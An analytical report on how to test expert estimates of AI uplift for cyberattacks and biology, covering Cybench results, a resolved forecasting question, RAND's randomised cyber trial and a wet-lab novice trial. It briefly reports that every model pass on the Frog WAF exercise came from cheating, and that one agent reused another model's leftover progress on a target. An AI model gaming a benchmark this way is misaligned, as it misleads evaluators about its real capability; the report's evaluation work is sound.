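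The pilot's higher figure, 40–65%, is a conditional estimate that applies only to a model that can solve the whole Cybench benchmark. When Murray and colleagues published it, no model came close to this. If the number of malware attacks had stayed flat for the next year, that would not have counted against the estimate, because the experts had made no claim about what would happen without such a model.

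The condition therefore needs its own resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for what evidence settles a question and how. For Cybench, these would have to specify at least how often a model must succeed and whether it gets help. A model that solves an exercise on 10% of its attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30 independent attempts. It would probably pass if "can solve" means succeeding once in 30 attempts, but fail badly if it means succeeding reliably. Some models also get help in the form of exercises broken into smaller steps, and the leaderboard on the Cybench website lists their scores separately.

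In 2024, the condition was far from being met. *Cybench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, tested eight models, and none solved Frog WAF, the hardest exercise in the pilot, even when it was split into smaller steps. The more recent results below come from two of Anthropic's system cards and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers models that anyone can download and run.

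| Model | Exercises run | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 of 40 | Average success per attempt | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 of 40 | Solved within 30 attempts | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 35 of 40 | Average success per attempt, ten attempts each | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40 of 40 | Solved within ten attempts | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 40 of 40 | Solved within ten attempts | 25% |
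| Llama 4 Maverick | 40 of 40 | Solved within ten attempts | 17.5% |

When the condition was met depends on how it is read. If one success is enough, Opus 4.6 met it in February 2026 on the exercises that Anthropic ran. If the model has to succeed consistently, Mythos Preview met it in April. A strict judge could still require all 40 exercises, since Anthropic left some out for technical reasons. Ten successes out of ten is also only modest evidence about any one exercise, because a model with a true success rate of 75% would get that result about 6% of the time. But 350 successes in a row leave little doubt that the average success rate is high. It seems fair to say that the strongest models have met the condition.

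A model can give a correct answer without solving the exercise. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) found that, when no instructions discouraged cheating, every pass on Frog WAF came from cheating. The estimate's criteria should therefore say that only a solution reached without cheating counts.

The other is access. The pilot's experts assumed that the criminals had full use of the model, but Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, mainly so they could secure their own systems. Researchers running a trial could give participants such a model and test the estimate directly, but analysts of real attacks can't assume that the attackers had one. The three downloadable models in the table date from 2025 and are far from meeting the condition, though newer ones may do better.

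The pilot's scale also cannot distinguish between models that have reached the top of Cybench, as some now have. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer distinguish between models, and Anthropic considers Cybench saturated. Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests, and Anthropic says that its successor, Mythos 5.1, is at least as good as Mythos 5, yet the pilot's estimate for all three is 40–65%. If a trial with Mythos 5.1 found a success rate of 80%, the experts could fairly reply that they had estimated the effect of a weaker model. The best test would therefore use a model that only just meets the estimate's condition.

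It would also help to record each group's answer separately before the outcome is known. On Frog WAF, for example, a result of 55% would fall within the published range even though both groups were wrong by about 17 points.

### A question that has resolved

*Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) specified many of the items on the checklist. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has since ended, opened the question on 19 December 2025. It covered critical national infrastructure in any G20 country before 1 July 2026 and drew 327 forecasts from 67 people. The final crowd forecast was 4%, and the question resolved "no".

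An attack had to pass three tests to count as a "yes". The first was that AI played a substantial part in carrying it out. AI-written phishing messages were enough, as was credible reporting that called the attack "AI-enabled", "AI-powered" or something similar. A journalist's or security company's choice of words could therefore decide the answer. The question's background text cites a survey in which half the respondents at critical infrastructure organisations said they had faced an AI-powered attack in the past year. If people use the term that freely, a fairly ordinary attack could pass. An attack that relied heavily on AI could also fail if nobody noticed AI's role, which is difficult to establish in malware even for investigators who have the code.

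The second test required a G20 government, a major security company, a large technology company's security division or a recognised international body to link the attack to a state or a state-backed group. The link did not have to be definitive. A group without confirmed state backing could qualify if it appeared on an established list as having suspected ties to a government. All the conditions had to be met before 1 July, so on a literal reading an attack in June that a government attributed in August would not count. The criteria include no rule on whether the judge should wait for late attributions.

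The third test was measurable disruption. A two-hour outage or losses above $1 million could qualify, and the list of infrastructure included hospitals and government services. Spying alone did not count, which would have excluded the best-known case at the time, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. That campaign, in which AI reportedly did 80–90% of the work, fits the first two tests well.

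The boundary was less clear when victims switched off their own systems. A forced shutdown counted as disruption, but disruption caused solely by defensive measures did not. If a water company found intruders in its network and disconnected everything for a day, a judge could defend either answer. The rule on countries was much clearer. Only the G20's 19 individual member countries counted, so an attack on the Spanish grid would not have counted, even though Spain belongs to the European Union, which is a G20 member.

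The RAND Forecasting Initiative listed the kinds of sources that could settle the question but did not name a judge, and its archive gives the outcome without reasons. The outcome shows only that the organisers found no publicly reported attack that passed all three tests. It would have been the same if victims had not disclosed an attack or investigators had never looked for AI. A "yes" would also have been hard to interpret, since the attackers might have caused the same outage without AI. The question was about how often such attacks occur, and only indirectly about uplift.

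The result is also weak evidence of how good the forecasters were. If the true chance of such an attack was 4%, the probability of seeing none was 96%. If the true chance was 20%, that probability was still 80%. The outcome is only 1.2 times as probable under the first figure as under the second, so it is only slight evidence against a forecast of 20%. Having 67 forecasters doesn't help, because they were all forecasting the same outcome.

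The 4% was also the forecasters' last figure before the question closed, when nearly all of the six months had passed. Part of it may have reflected doubt about how the organisers would judge incidents that had already happened. An estimate locked in December would be a fairer test, although we would still learn little from a single "no". With 25 independent questions of this kind, it would become easier to distinguish a 4% probability from a 20% one. The chance of no events is 36% if each has a 4% probability, but only 0.4% if each has a 20% probability.

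## Testing attack estimates with controlled trials

A controlled trial produces many outcomes at once, whereas the forecasting question about state-backed attacks produced only one, a "no" after six months. If 150 people attempt the same attack in a trial, there are 150 results, and the organisers know which people had AI. An uplift trial gives people AI or withholds it at random, and the measured uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates. Researchers can compare this difference with experts' estimates as long as the experts gave them without knowing the result.

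### What the organisers have to fix

Random assignment matters because people who choose to work with AI differ from people who don't. In a randomised trial, skilled people are equally likely to end up in either group. Hack The Box, which sells hacking training, compared teams in one of its contests, apparently without assigning any of them at random. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that 120 teams had AI agents and 958 did not. Among teams that attempted at least one challenge, 73.3% of those with AI succeeded, against 46% of the others. But teams that can connect an AI agent to their hacking tools may well have been better to begin with.

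The organisers also decide what the control group may use. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run uplift studies, nearly all of them randomised controlled trials (RCTs). Some of these studies allowed the control group only basic internet search or other non-AI tools, while others gave it human experts or alternative software. SaferAI's baseline assumes little or no use of AI, so a trial that gave its control group an older chatbot would probably measure a smaller uplift than SaferAI's experts estimated, even if the experts were right.

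A trial needs one main definition of success, set before it starts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) includes this among its 33 recommendations because researchers who measure many outcomes could otherwise pick the most impressive one afterwards. With ten independent outcomes and no real effect, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

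AI may help a beginner and a professional by very different amounts, so it makes sense to group participants by skill and compare results within each group. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) also includes attackers' skill, from novices to advanced groups, among the assumptions behind a threat model.

A trial's result usually informs one term of a risk model, the probability that an attempted attack or one of its steps succeeds. In SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks*, experts infer such probabilities from benchmark scores. A trial could measure them instead, for one AI system and one kind of attacker. It can't measure how many criminals would adopt the system or how much damage they would do.

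### The RAND trial

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to run a trial of this kind between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 157 participants worked on challenges in network operations, operating systems and software vulnerabilities, including three attack chains, each a series of steps making up a complete attack. Half of the participants had AI tools, whose models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

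The uplift in completing a whole chain was generally not statistically significant in any skill tier. On the harder chains, nearly everyone failed with or without AI. On the easiest, novices with AI did 18 percentage points better than novices without it, while the gap among technical participants was 5 points. Aguirre and colleagues call this limited evidence that AI helps novices more. In the Hack The Box contest, by contrast, less skilled teams did worse with AI, but it is hard to know why without random assignment.

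The effect of an 18-point increase on a risk model's estimate depends on the control group's success rate. Because the model multiplies its terms, an increase from 10% to 28% would almost triple the expected damage, while an increase from 60% to 78% would raise it by 30%.

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. If so, AI might also increase the number of attackers, because some beginners who would otherwise have given up would continue. The trial is at most weak evidence for this, since its participants had already agreed to take part.

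The trial also gives weak evidence about the number of attempts. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. If time were the only constraint, the novices' speedup would let a group that makes ten attempts per year make 22. In the risk model's invented example, those extra attempts would increase the damage more than the higher success rates of 2.8% did.

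The speed figures cover only people who finished, which could bias the comparison. Random assignment makes the two full groups comparable, but the finishers in one group may differ from those in the other. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish, but slowly, they would lower the AI group's average speed, and the comparison would understate how much AI sped up the other finishers.

The same problem affects later steps in a chain. Suppose each group has 100 people. Without AI, 20 reach the second step and 10 of them complete it (50%). With AI, 40 reach it and 16 complete it (40%). The rate may be lower only because AI brought less skilled people to the second step, not because it made that step harder. To measure AI's effect on a later step, the organisers would have to start everyone at that step, much as experts in the malware pilot were told to assume that the phishing had worked.

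Half of the participants with AI (about 39 people) met at least one refusal, and 40% of those (about 16) needed three or more follow-up requests. The pilot's experts had assumed that criminals had full use of the model, so the trial tested a different condition. Its result may be closer to what a beginner with an ordinary account would achieve, but an attacker using a model without safeguards could do better. Refusals are probably not the only limit. In early 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda found that models complied with most requests for realistic cyber assistance, but their answers were only moderately accurate.

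### How many people a trial needs

"Not statistically significant" means that chance alone could plausibly have produced a gap as large as the one observed. It doesn't mean that the uplift is zero. A small trial will often miss a real effect, and the probability of detecting one of a given size is called the trial's power. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

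n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The values 1.96, for the 5% test, and 0.84, for 80% power, come from the normal distribution. For rates of 25% and 35%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.2275) / 0.01, or 326 people per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, detecting a gap half as large requires roughly four times as many people.

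The table also shows the numbers for a stricter 0.5% test, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims about the effects of AI.

| Without AI | With AI | People per group, 5% test | People per group, 0.5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 1,248 | 2,117 |
| 25% | 35% | 326 | 553 |
| 25% | 46% | 78 | 132 |
| 25% | 58% | 32 | 53 |

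The first two rows cover the pilot's estimate for the models of early 2025. RAND had about 78 people per group, which is enough to reliably detect a gap of about 21 percentage points if the control group succeeds 25% of the time. If the true uplift were ten points, a trial of this size would produce a significant result only about 28% of the time. If it were five points, the figure would be about 11%, not much higher than if AI had no effect.

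RAND's statistically insignificant result does not refute the pilot's estimate. Even if exactly 25% of each group had succeeded, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of uplifts compatible with the data) would have run from −14 to +14 points. That range includes no uplift, the pilot's five to ten points, and the 13 points that Group B expected from a much stronger model. Narrowing the interval to ±10 points would have required about 145 people per group. The trial also tests the estimate only loosely, because the pilot asked about a criminal group creating malware with older models, while RAND observed individuals attempting whole attacks.

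The pilot's higher estimate would be much easier to test. The five experts' average was about 58% for a model that can solve the hardest exercise, and a trial with 32 people per group would usually distinguish that from 25%. The trial would need such a model and participants with full use of it.

Splitting participants into skill tiers reduces statistical power further. Suppose half of RAND's participants were novices, and 25% of those without AI and 43% of those with it completed the easiest chain. The confidence interval for the novices' 18-point uplift would run from about −3 to +39 points. Under similar assumptions for the technical participants, the interval for the 13-point difference in uplift between the tiers would run from −16 to +42. Showing that AI helps one tier more than another takes roughly four times the sample needed to detect an overall effect, according to *Principles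 and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

The 0.5% test seems a questionable choice for misuse trials. It makes false reports of uplift less likely, which is sensible when a company wants to advertise its product. But with 78 people per group, it would also cut the chance of detecting a ten-point uplift from 28% to 8%. When the task is a cyberattack, missing a real uplift may do more harm than reporting a false one.

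When almost everyone fails, a trial can also miss a success rate high enough to matter. If none of 78 people with AI completed a difficult chain of steps, the true success rate could still be almost 4%. That is nearly double the 2% rate in the invented example, where 1,000 attempts a year led to $100 million in damage. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest also scoring each part of a task, which would at least show whether AI gets people closer to completing it.

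Few trials are large enough to detect small effects. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. A trial of 110 people, split into two groups of 55, can reliably detect only a gap of about 25 percentage points or more if the baseline success rate is 25%. The security researcher Anna-Marie Ortloff and her colleagues found that many studies in their field don't calculate statistical power and may miss even large effects.

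One difficulty is recruiting enough participants. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, researchers invited more than 7,000 people. More than 2,000 registered, and 527 usable red teams (participants who play the attacker) remained after vetting. An even split across the study's four domains and three experimental groups would have put about 44 teams in each combination. The trial proposed earlier for the pilot's estimate, with teams of three IT workers, would be even harder to staff. Distinguishing 32% from 25% with 80% power takes 649 teams in each of two groups, or almost 3,900 people.

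### Agents on the same challenges

Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND published a follow-up in which Claude Code solved the same challenges in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The people in the trial had eight hours. The researchers used Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models with prompts that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and intervened only minimally, to deal with unresponsive processes.

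RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. This is a reasonable inference, but the follow-up had no novices, no new control group and no random assignment. The researchers measured what the software could do and inferred what its users could do. A beginner might fail to install the program, stop when it hangs or misunderstand what it has found, and each of these would count as a failure in a trial.

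The missing control group matters less than usual on the harder challenges. When almost everyone fails in eight hours and an agent succeeds in one hour, luck or a different set of volunteers is unlikely to explain the gap. The control group matters more on the easiest chain, because some people could complete it without AI, and the size of the uplift depends on how many could.

The follow-up also shows why each run needs to start with a clean target system. One model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the system. RAND rightly treats this as a warning about incompletely repaired systems. In a trial, such reuse would also mean that the second model's result was partly the first model's work.

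A trial's results can stop reflecting current risk before they are published. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimates of how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is growing, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that projection. RAND describes the models in its trial as the frontier of August 2025. At the 4.7-month rate, the models available when the trial's results appeared at the end of May 2026 could complete tasks about four times as long.

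The same model can be more useful to an attacker who lets it use more tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on simulated corporate and industrial networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill. A trial's result therefore applies to the token budget tested as well as the model.

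An old trial can still be used to check expert estimates about the system it tested. If an expert made an estimate about GPT-5 in 2025, a trial of GPT-5 can provide evidence for or against that estimate even years later. But it provides little evidence about what criminals can do with newer systems.

The control group's results probably stay valid longer than the AI group's, since people's unaided skills change slowly. Researchers could reuse the control results to evaluate new tools, as RAND in effect did. But without random assignment, the new participants might differ from the earlier ones. Researchers would also have to make sure that the two sets of participants had comparable experience with AI, because people become more familiar with LLMs within six months, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees points out.

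### Volunteers, tools and targets

Larger groups reduce the role of luck, but volunteers may still behave differently from criminals. Paskov and colleagues note that the attackers of greatest interest usually can't be recruited, and that the students or professionals who replace them have different motives and constraints. A volunteer who is stuck after three hours may give up, whereas a criminal hoping for a ransom may keep going. A trial could therefore overstate how much AI helps criminals if AI mainly keeps people motivated, since determined criminals need less encouragement, or understate it if AI mainly helps people who persist with it.

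Paying volunteers for success can bring their motivation closer to a criminal's, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat by using AI. Such cheating is easy, and one interviewee contrasts this with a drug trial, where the control group probably can't get the drug. Suppose the true success rates are 25% without AI and 35% with it, but a fifth of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits fully. The control group's rate rises to 27%, the gap shrinks to eight points, and the trial needs 521 people per group instead of 326.

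Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest restricted laptops, blocked websites, and a chance to admit to cheating after the trial without penalty. The organisers could then exclude the results of those who admit to cheating. But people who cheat may be more ambitious or more stuck than the others, so excluding them changes who is in the control group. A better default, from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, is to analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to and report the effect among people who followed the rules as a secondary check.

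A trial's result also depends on how much practice participants have had with AI. An interviewee at an AI company expects little uplift for someone who has never used such tools, but thinks the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Interviewees suggest training participants beforehand, or measuring their experience and balancing it between the groups, as the weapons study tried to do. Training is probably better for testing an estimate about criminals who already know the tools, but it would distort a test of an estimate about complete beginners, because their inexperience is part of what the trial is supposed to measure.

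The AI can change during a trial. A researcher preparing a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues about "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" after an update. If an update arrives halfway through a trial, when most of the strongest participants have already finished, the result is hard to interpret. Providers could prevent this by guaranteeing access to a fixed version for the length of the trial. RAND's use of several models raises a related problem, because an average over them is not an estimate for any one of them.

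A time limit can hide uplift or exaggerate it. If a challenge takes most people 20 hours, both groups will fail it in an eight-hour trial. If AI only saves time, a short limit will make the time saved look like a large gain in skill. *Challenges and Solutions in Using Virtual Testbeds to Study Hacker Cognitive Constraints*, which draws on five experiments with human attackers, lists fitting tasks into the available time as one of the design problems. A pilot with people outside the trial can reveal tasks that nearly everyone passes or fails. The organisers could also record progress every hour to see whether the control group is catching up.

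The results of even a well-run trial apply only to the kinds of attack it tested. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule out uplift on others. The interviewees proposed a shared library of tasks, which would let organisations split the cost of covering more routes.

The most serious gap in the RAND trial may be that its targets were passive, with nobody there to notice an intruder and respond. RAND's follow-up recommends adding active defenders to future tests, though this costs much more and makes the result depend on how good the defenders are, and they may also have AI of their own. Adding defenders is probably the change that matters most for the pilot's disagreement, because a trial with passive targets could produce a success rate close to Group A's estimate even if Group B is right about real companies.

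## Forecasts of a laboratory trial compared with its result

A biology trial allowed a much closer comparison between forecast and result than RAND's trial, which only loosely tested the malware pilot's estimate. In August 2025, while the biology trial was running, its organisers approached the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. The institute asked 77 people what percentage of participants would succeed with and without LLMs, and collected their answers before the results were available.

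### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The organisers randomly assigned 76 people to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety filters off. The main measure, registered in advance, was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks.

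Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, but no scientific instruction. They had to find a method and choose the right materials themselves. The scientists who judged their samples didn't know which participants had access to LLMs.

Five of the 76 people without LLMs completed the core tasks (6.6%), and so did four of the 77 with them (5.2%).

Two details of the trial could have distorted a comparison with forecasts, but neither seems to matter much. First, Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. Even among the 128 who stayed, only five of 64 in one group and four of 64 in the other succeeded. Second, the organisers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the trial ended, but before they knew which participants had been given LLM access. They did this because they had supplied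 too little material for the original mark to be realistic. The lower mark could only have raised the success rates, so it can't explain why the forecasts were too high.

### The forecasts

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives median forecasts and the rates that Active Site had assumed when deciding how many people to recruit. The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups.

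| | Internet only | With LLMs | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 | 1.3 |
| Active Site's planning | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |
| 95% interval for the result | | | −9.9 to +6.9 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

(The gaps and ratios in the first three rows compare two medians, which may not match the gap or ratio that a typical forecaster had in mind.)

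All the forecasts were too high, but the trial doesn't necessarily contradict all of them, because with so few successes, luck could explain a fairly large miss. If each person has the same chance p of success and works independently, the number of successes among n people has mean n × p and standard deviation √(n × p × (1 − p)).

If the internet-only forecast of 12% were correct, the expected number of successes among 76 people would be 9.1, with a standard deviation of 2.8. Five people succeeded, which is about 1.5 standard deviations below that. A count of five or fewer would occur about 9% of the time at a true rate of 12%. The forecast was probably somewhat too high, but the result doesn't rule it out.

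If the LLM forecast of 27% were right, the expected number of successes among 77 people would be 20.8, with a standard deviation of 3.9. The trial had four, which is 4.3 standard deviations below that. A count of four or fewer would occur about once in a million trials, so the forecast was wrong. Even the superforecasters' lower forecast of 16% fits badly, since it would produce four or fewer successes only about 0.4% of the time.

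This arithmetic treats each forecast as an exact rate, but the forecasters also gave ranges. It therefore overstates the error of someone who answered 27% but thought that 4% was quite possible.

The 27% forecast also combines two judgments, one about beginners and one about LLMs. If the panel had known that 6.6% would succeed without LLMs and had kept its ratio of 2.25 between the groups, it would have forecast about 15% for the LLM group, so overrating beginners would account for slightly more than half of the 22-point error. If the panel had kept its 15-point gap instead, it would have forecast about 22%, and overrating LLMs would account for most of the error.

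The choice between gap and ratio also affects whether the trial contradicts the predicted uplift. The interval for the gap ends at +6.9 points, so it excludes the predictions in all four forecast rows, though it only narrowly excludes the superforecasters' 8 points. The interval for the ratio includes all four. If the true rates were 4% without LLMs and 9% with them, a ratio of 2.25, the average counts would be about three and seven, and counts of five and four would not be very surprising.

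The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 LLMs did not raise a beginner's chance of finishing within eight weeks by 15 percentage points, but poor evidence about whether they doubled a small chance. A risk model that multiplies its terms uses the ratio of the chance with LLMs to the chance without them.

### Were the superforecasters better?

The superforecasters were closest to the result on both questions and the virologists furthest away, but the evidence that forecasting skill beat laboratory knowledge is weak. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and found p-values of 0.065 for the LLM forecast and 0.18 for the internet-only one. When they compared the superforecasters with the two expert groups combined, the p-values were 0.24 and 0.73. None of the four meets the usual 5% standard. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups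 kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples, so the order could have differed in up to a quarter of them.

Another result from Parry and colleagues is somewhat stronger. They used 12 questions to identify the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the top 15 of the 77 forecasters would include no virologists only about 1.5% of the time. But Parry and colleagues tried other cut-offs before settling on the top 15, and they call the choice arbitrary.

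Even a clear difference in accuracy would be hard to interpret, because everyone was forecasting the same trial. The virologists forecast higher success rates than the trial found. If 35% of beginners had succeeded, the virologists would have looked like the best forecasters, with the same knowledge and habits. However, Hong and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters on average overestimate the effects of social science experiments, so a habit of guessing low may be a real advantage, though it would take several trials to find out.

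The virologists had the smallest ratio of the three groups, about 1.3, which was also the closest to the trial's best estimate of the uplift per task.

### What happened on each task

According to Hong and colleagues, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if LLMs had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. The individual tasks had more successes, so they give more information, and their results can be compared with the rates that Active Site assumed before the trial.

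| Core task | Without LLMs: assumed | Without LLMs: observed | With LLMs: assumed | With LLMs: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |

The planners were about right on the baseline for growing cells but far too optimistic about the baselines for the other two tasks. They expected LLMs to help most with assembling DNA, by 27 points, but the LLM group did slightly worse on that task. They expected LLMs to help least with growing cells, where the LLM group did 14 points better. That difference was not quite statistically significant among all participants (p = 0.059) but was significant among those who stayed (p = 0.025).

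The LLM group also had small leads on the two tasks outside the core, measuring small volumes of liquid accurately and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs multiply a beginner's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated about an 86% probability that LLMs help at all. They designed this analysis after the trial, so it should count for less than the registered measure. The interval includes a slightly lower chance of success, no effect, and a more than twofold improvement, so a moderate uplift is compatible with five successes against four.

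Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* adds that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. If two more people in the LLM group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate, at 7.8% against 6.6%.

The estimate of 1.42 is for a single task. Applying it to each of the three core tasks would give 1.42³, or about 2.9, for the whole sequence. The same statistical model's direct estimate for the sequence is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

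Multiplying the success rates themselves has the opposite problem and gives too low an estimate. Nine people in the group without LLMs produced the virus, and 18% of that group assembled DNA. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, one or two of the nine would have completed everything. Five did, presumably because the same capable people tended to succeed at both. Active Site's planning had assumed that success at assembling DNA was independent of the other two tasks. A risk model built on that assumption can underestimate the chance of completing a whole attack even if its estimate for each step is accurate.

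In the LLM group, 14 people produced the virus but only four completed every task. The other ten presumably did not complete the DNA task, since they had to grow cells successfully before attempting to produce the virus. So LLMs may have helped more people reach the last step without getting them through the DNA task.

Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into smaller steps, and the LLM group was ahead on 21 of 22. A lead on an early step tends to carry over to later ones, so these 21 leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be.

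### Written answers and laboratory work

Eight days after Hong and colleagues published their results, a second trial appeared to contradict them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve in writing or on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Active Site's participants had used many of the same models. The two trials' ratios measure different things, so it is a coincidence that this interval starts almost exactly where the laboratory trial's interval of 0.74 to 2.62 ends.

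The written trial was smaller and less strictly designed than the other trial. Ten people without a science background answered the questions for six of the eight problem sets, switching between working with and without LLMs in a fixed order. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, worked on the other two sets, usually one task each. Many answers from ten people can be convincing evidence that LLMs helped those ten, but they are weaker evidence of how much the benefit varies among beginners in general.

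Zhang and colleagues also report that beginners with LLMs beat experts on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison. The margin was small on one virology test, where the beginners scored 28% and the experts 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The LLMs often did better alone than when beginners used them, which suggests that the beginners were not using them well.

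An expert who had predicted a large uplift could cite the written trial, and one who had predicted almost none could cite the laboratory trial. Which of them was right depends on what they were estimating. The written trial is the better test of a beginner's chance of finding the correct answer to a technical question, and the laboratory trial is the better test of a beginner's chance of making something that works. An estimate such as "LLMs give novices substantial uplift in biology" doesn't specify which of these outcomes it is about.

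In a risk model of a biological attack, I would keep the success estimate consistent with laboratory results where they exist, because an attacker has to produce something, not just describe it.

Even the laboratory trial did not closely reproduce an attack, because Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish.

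### Unskilled hands or bad advice

There are two main explanations for why LLMs that do so well on written tests helped so little in the laboratory. One is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing something and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, which fits this explanation. The other is that the LLMs gave incorrect advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analysed transcripts from the trial and found that they often did, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

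The results for the separate tasks seem to favour the second explanation. Growing cells is supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the beginners managed it without LLMs, and the clearest benefit from LLMs was on this task. Assembling DNA depends more on analysis at a computer, but Hong and colleagues found that the models often got the sequences and materials wrong. A beginner would struggle to notice such mistakes.

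How people used the LLMs may also have affected the result. About 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a photograph of their work to ask what had gone wrong. But heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the LLM group became less convinced that LLMs were helping, while the group without them became more convinced that LLMs would have helped.

Better models may change little if practical skill is the main barrier, but the trial's result could go out of date quickly if the main barrier is bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models give more accurate advice.

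### Outbreak forecasts after the result

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability that a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, the same as the experts' baseline in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The 15 forecasters who were most accurate about the trial had a similar median, 0.18%.

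Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, after learning the result. Twenty-six lowered their outbreak forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median among the 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If people had been as likely to raise their forecasts as to lower them, a split as uneven as 26 to nine would occur about 0.6% of the time, so the shift was probably not random. It is less certain that the trial caused all of the shift, because the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts and no comparison group answered again without learning the result.

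A small revision is reasonable because the question covers laboratory accidents and experienced attackers as well as beginners, and it concerns 2028, when people will be using other models. The forecasters also expected only a partial link between the trial's results and outbreak risk. When they were asked to suppose that a repeat of the trial found success rates of 5% without LLMs and 25% with them, they gave a median outbreak risk of 0.7%. They therefore associated a fivefold uplift in the laboratory with roughly a doubling of the risk.

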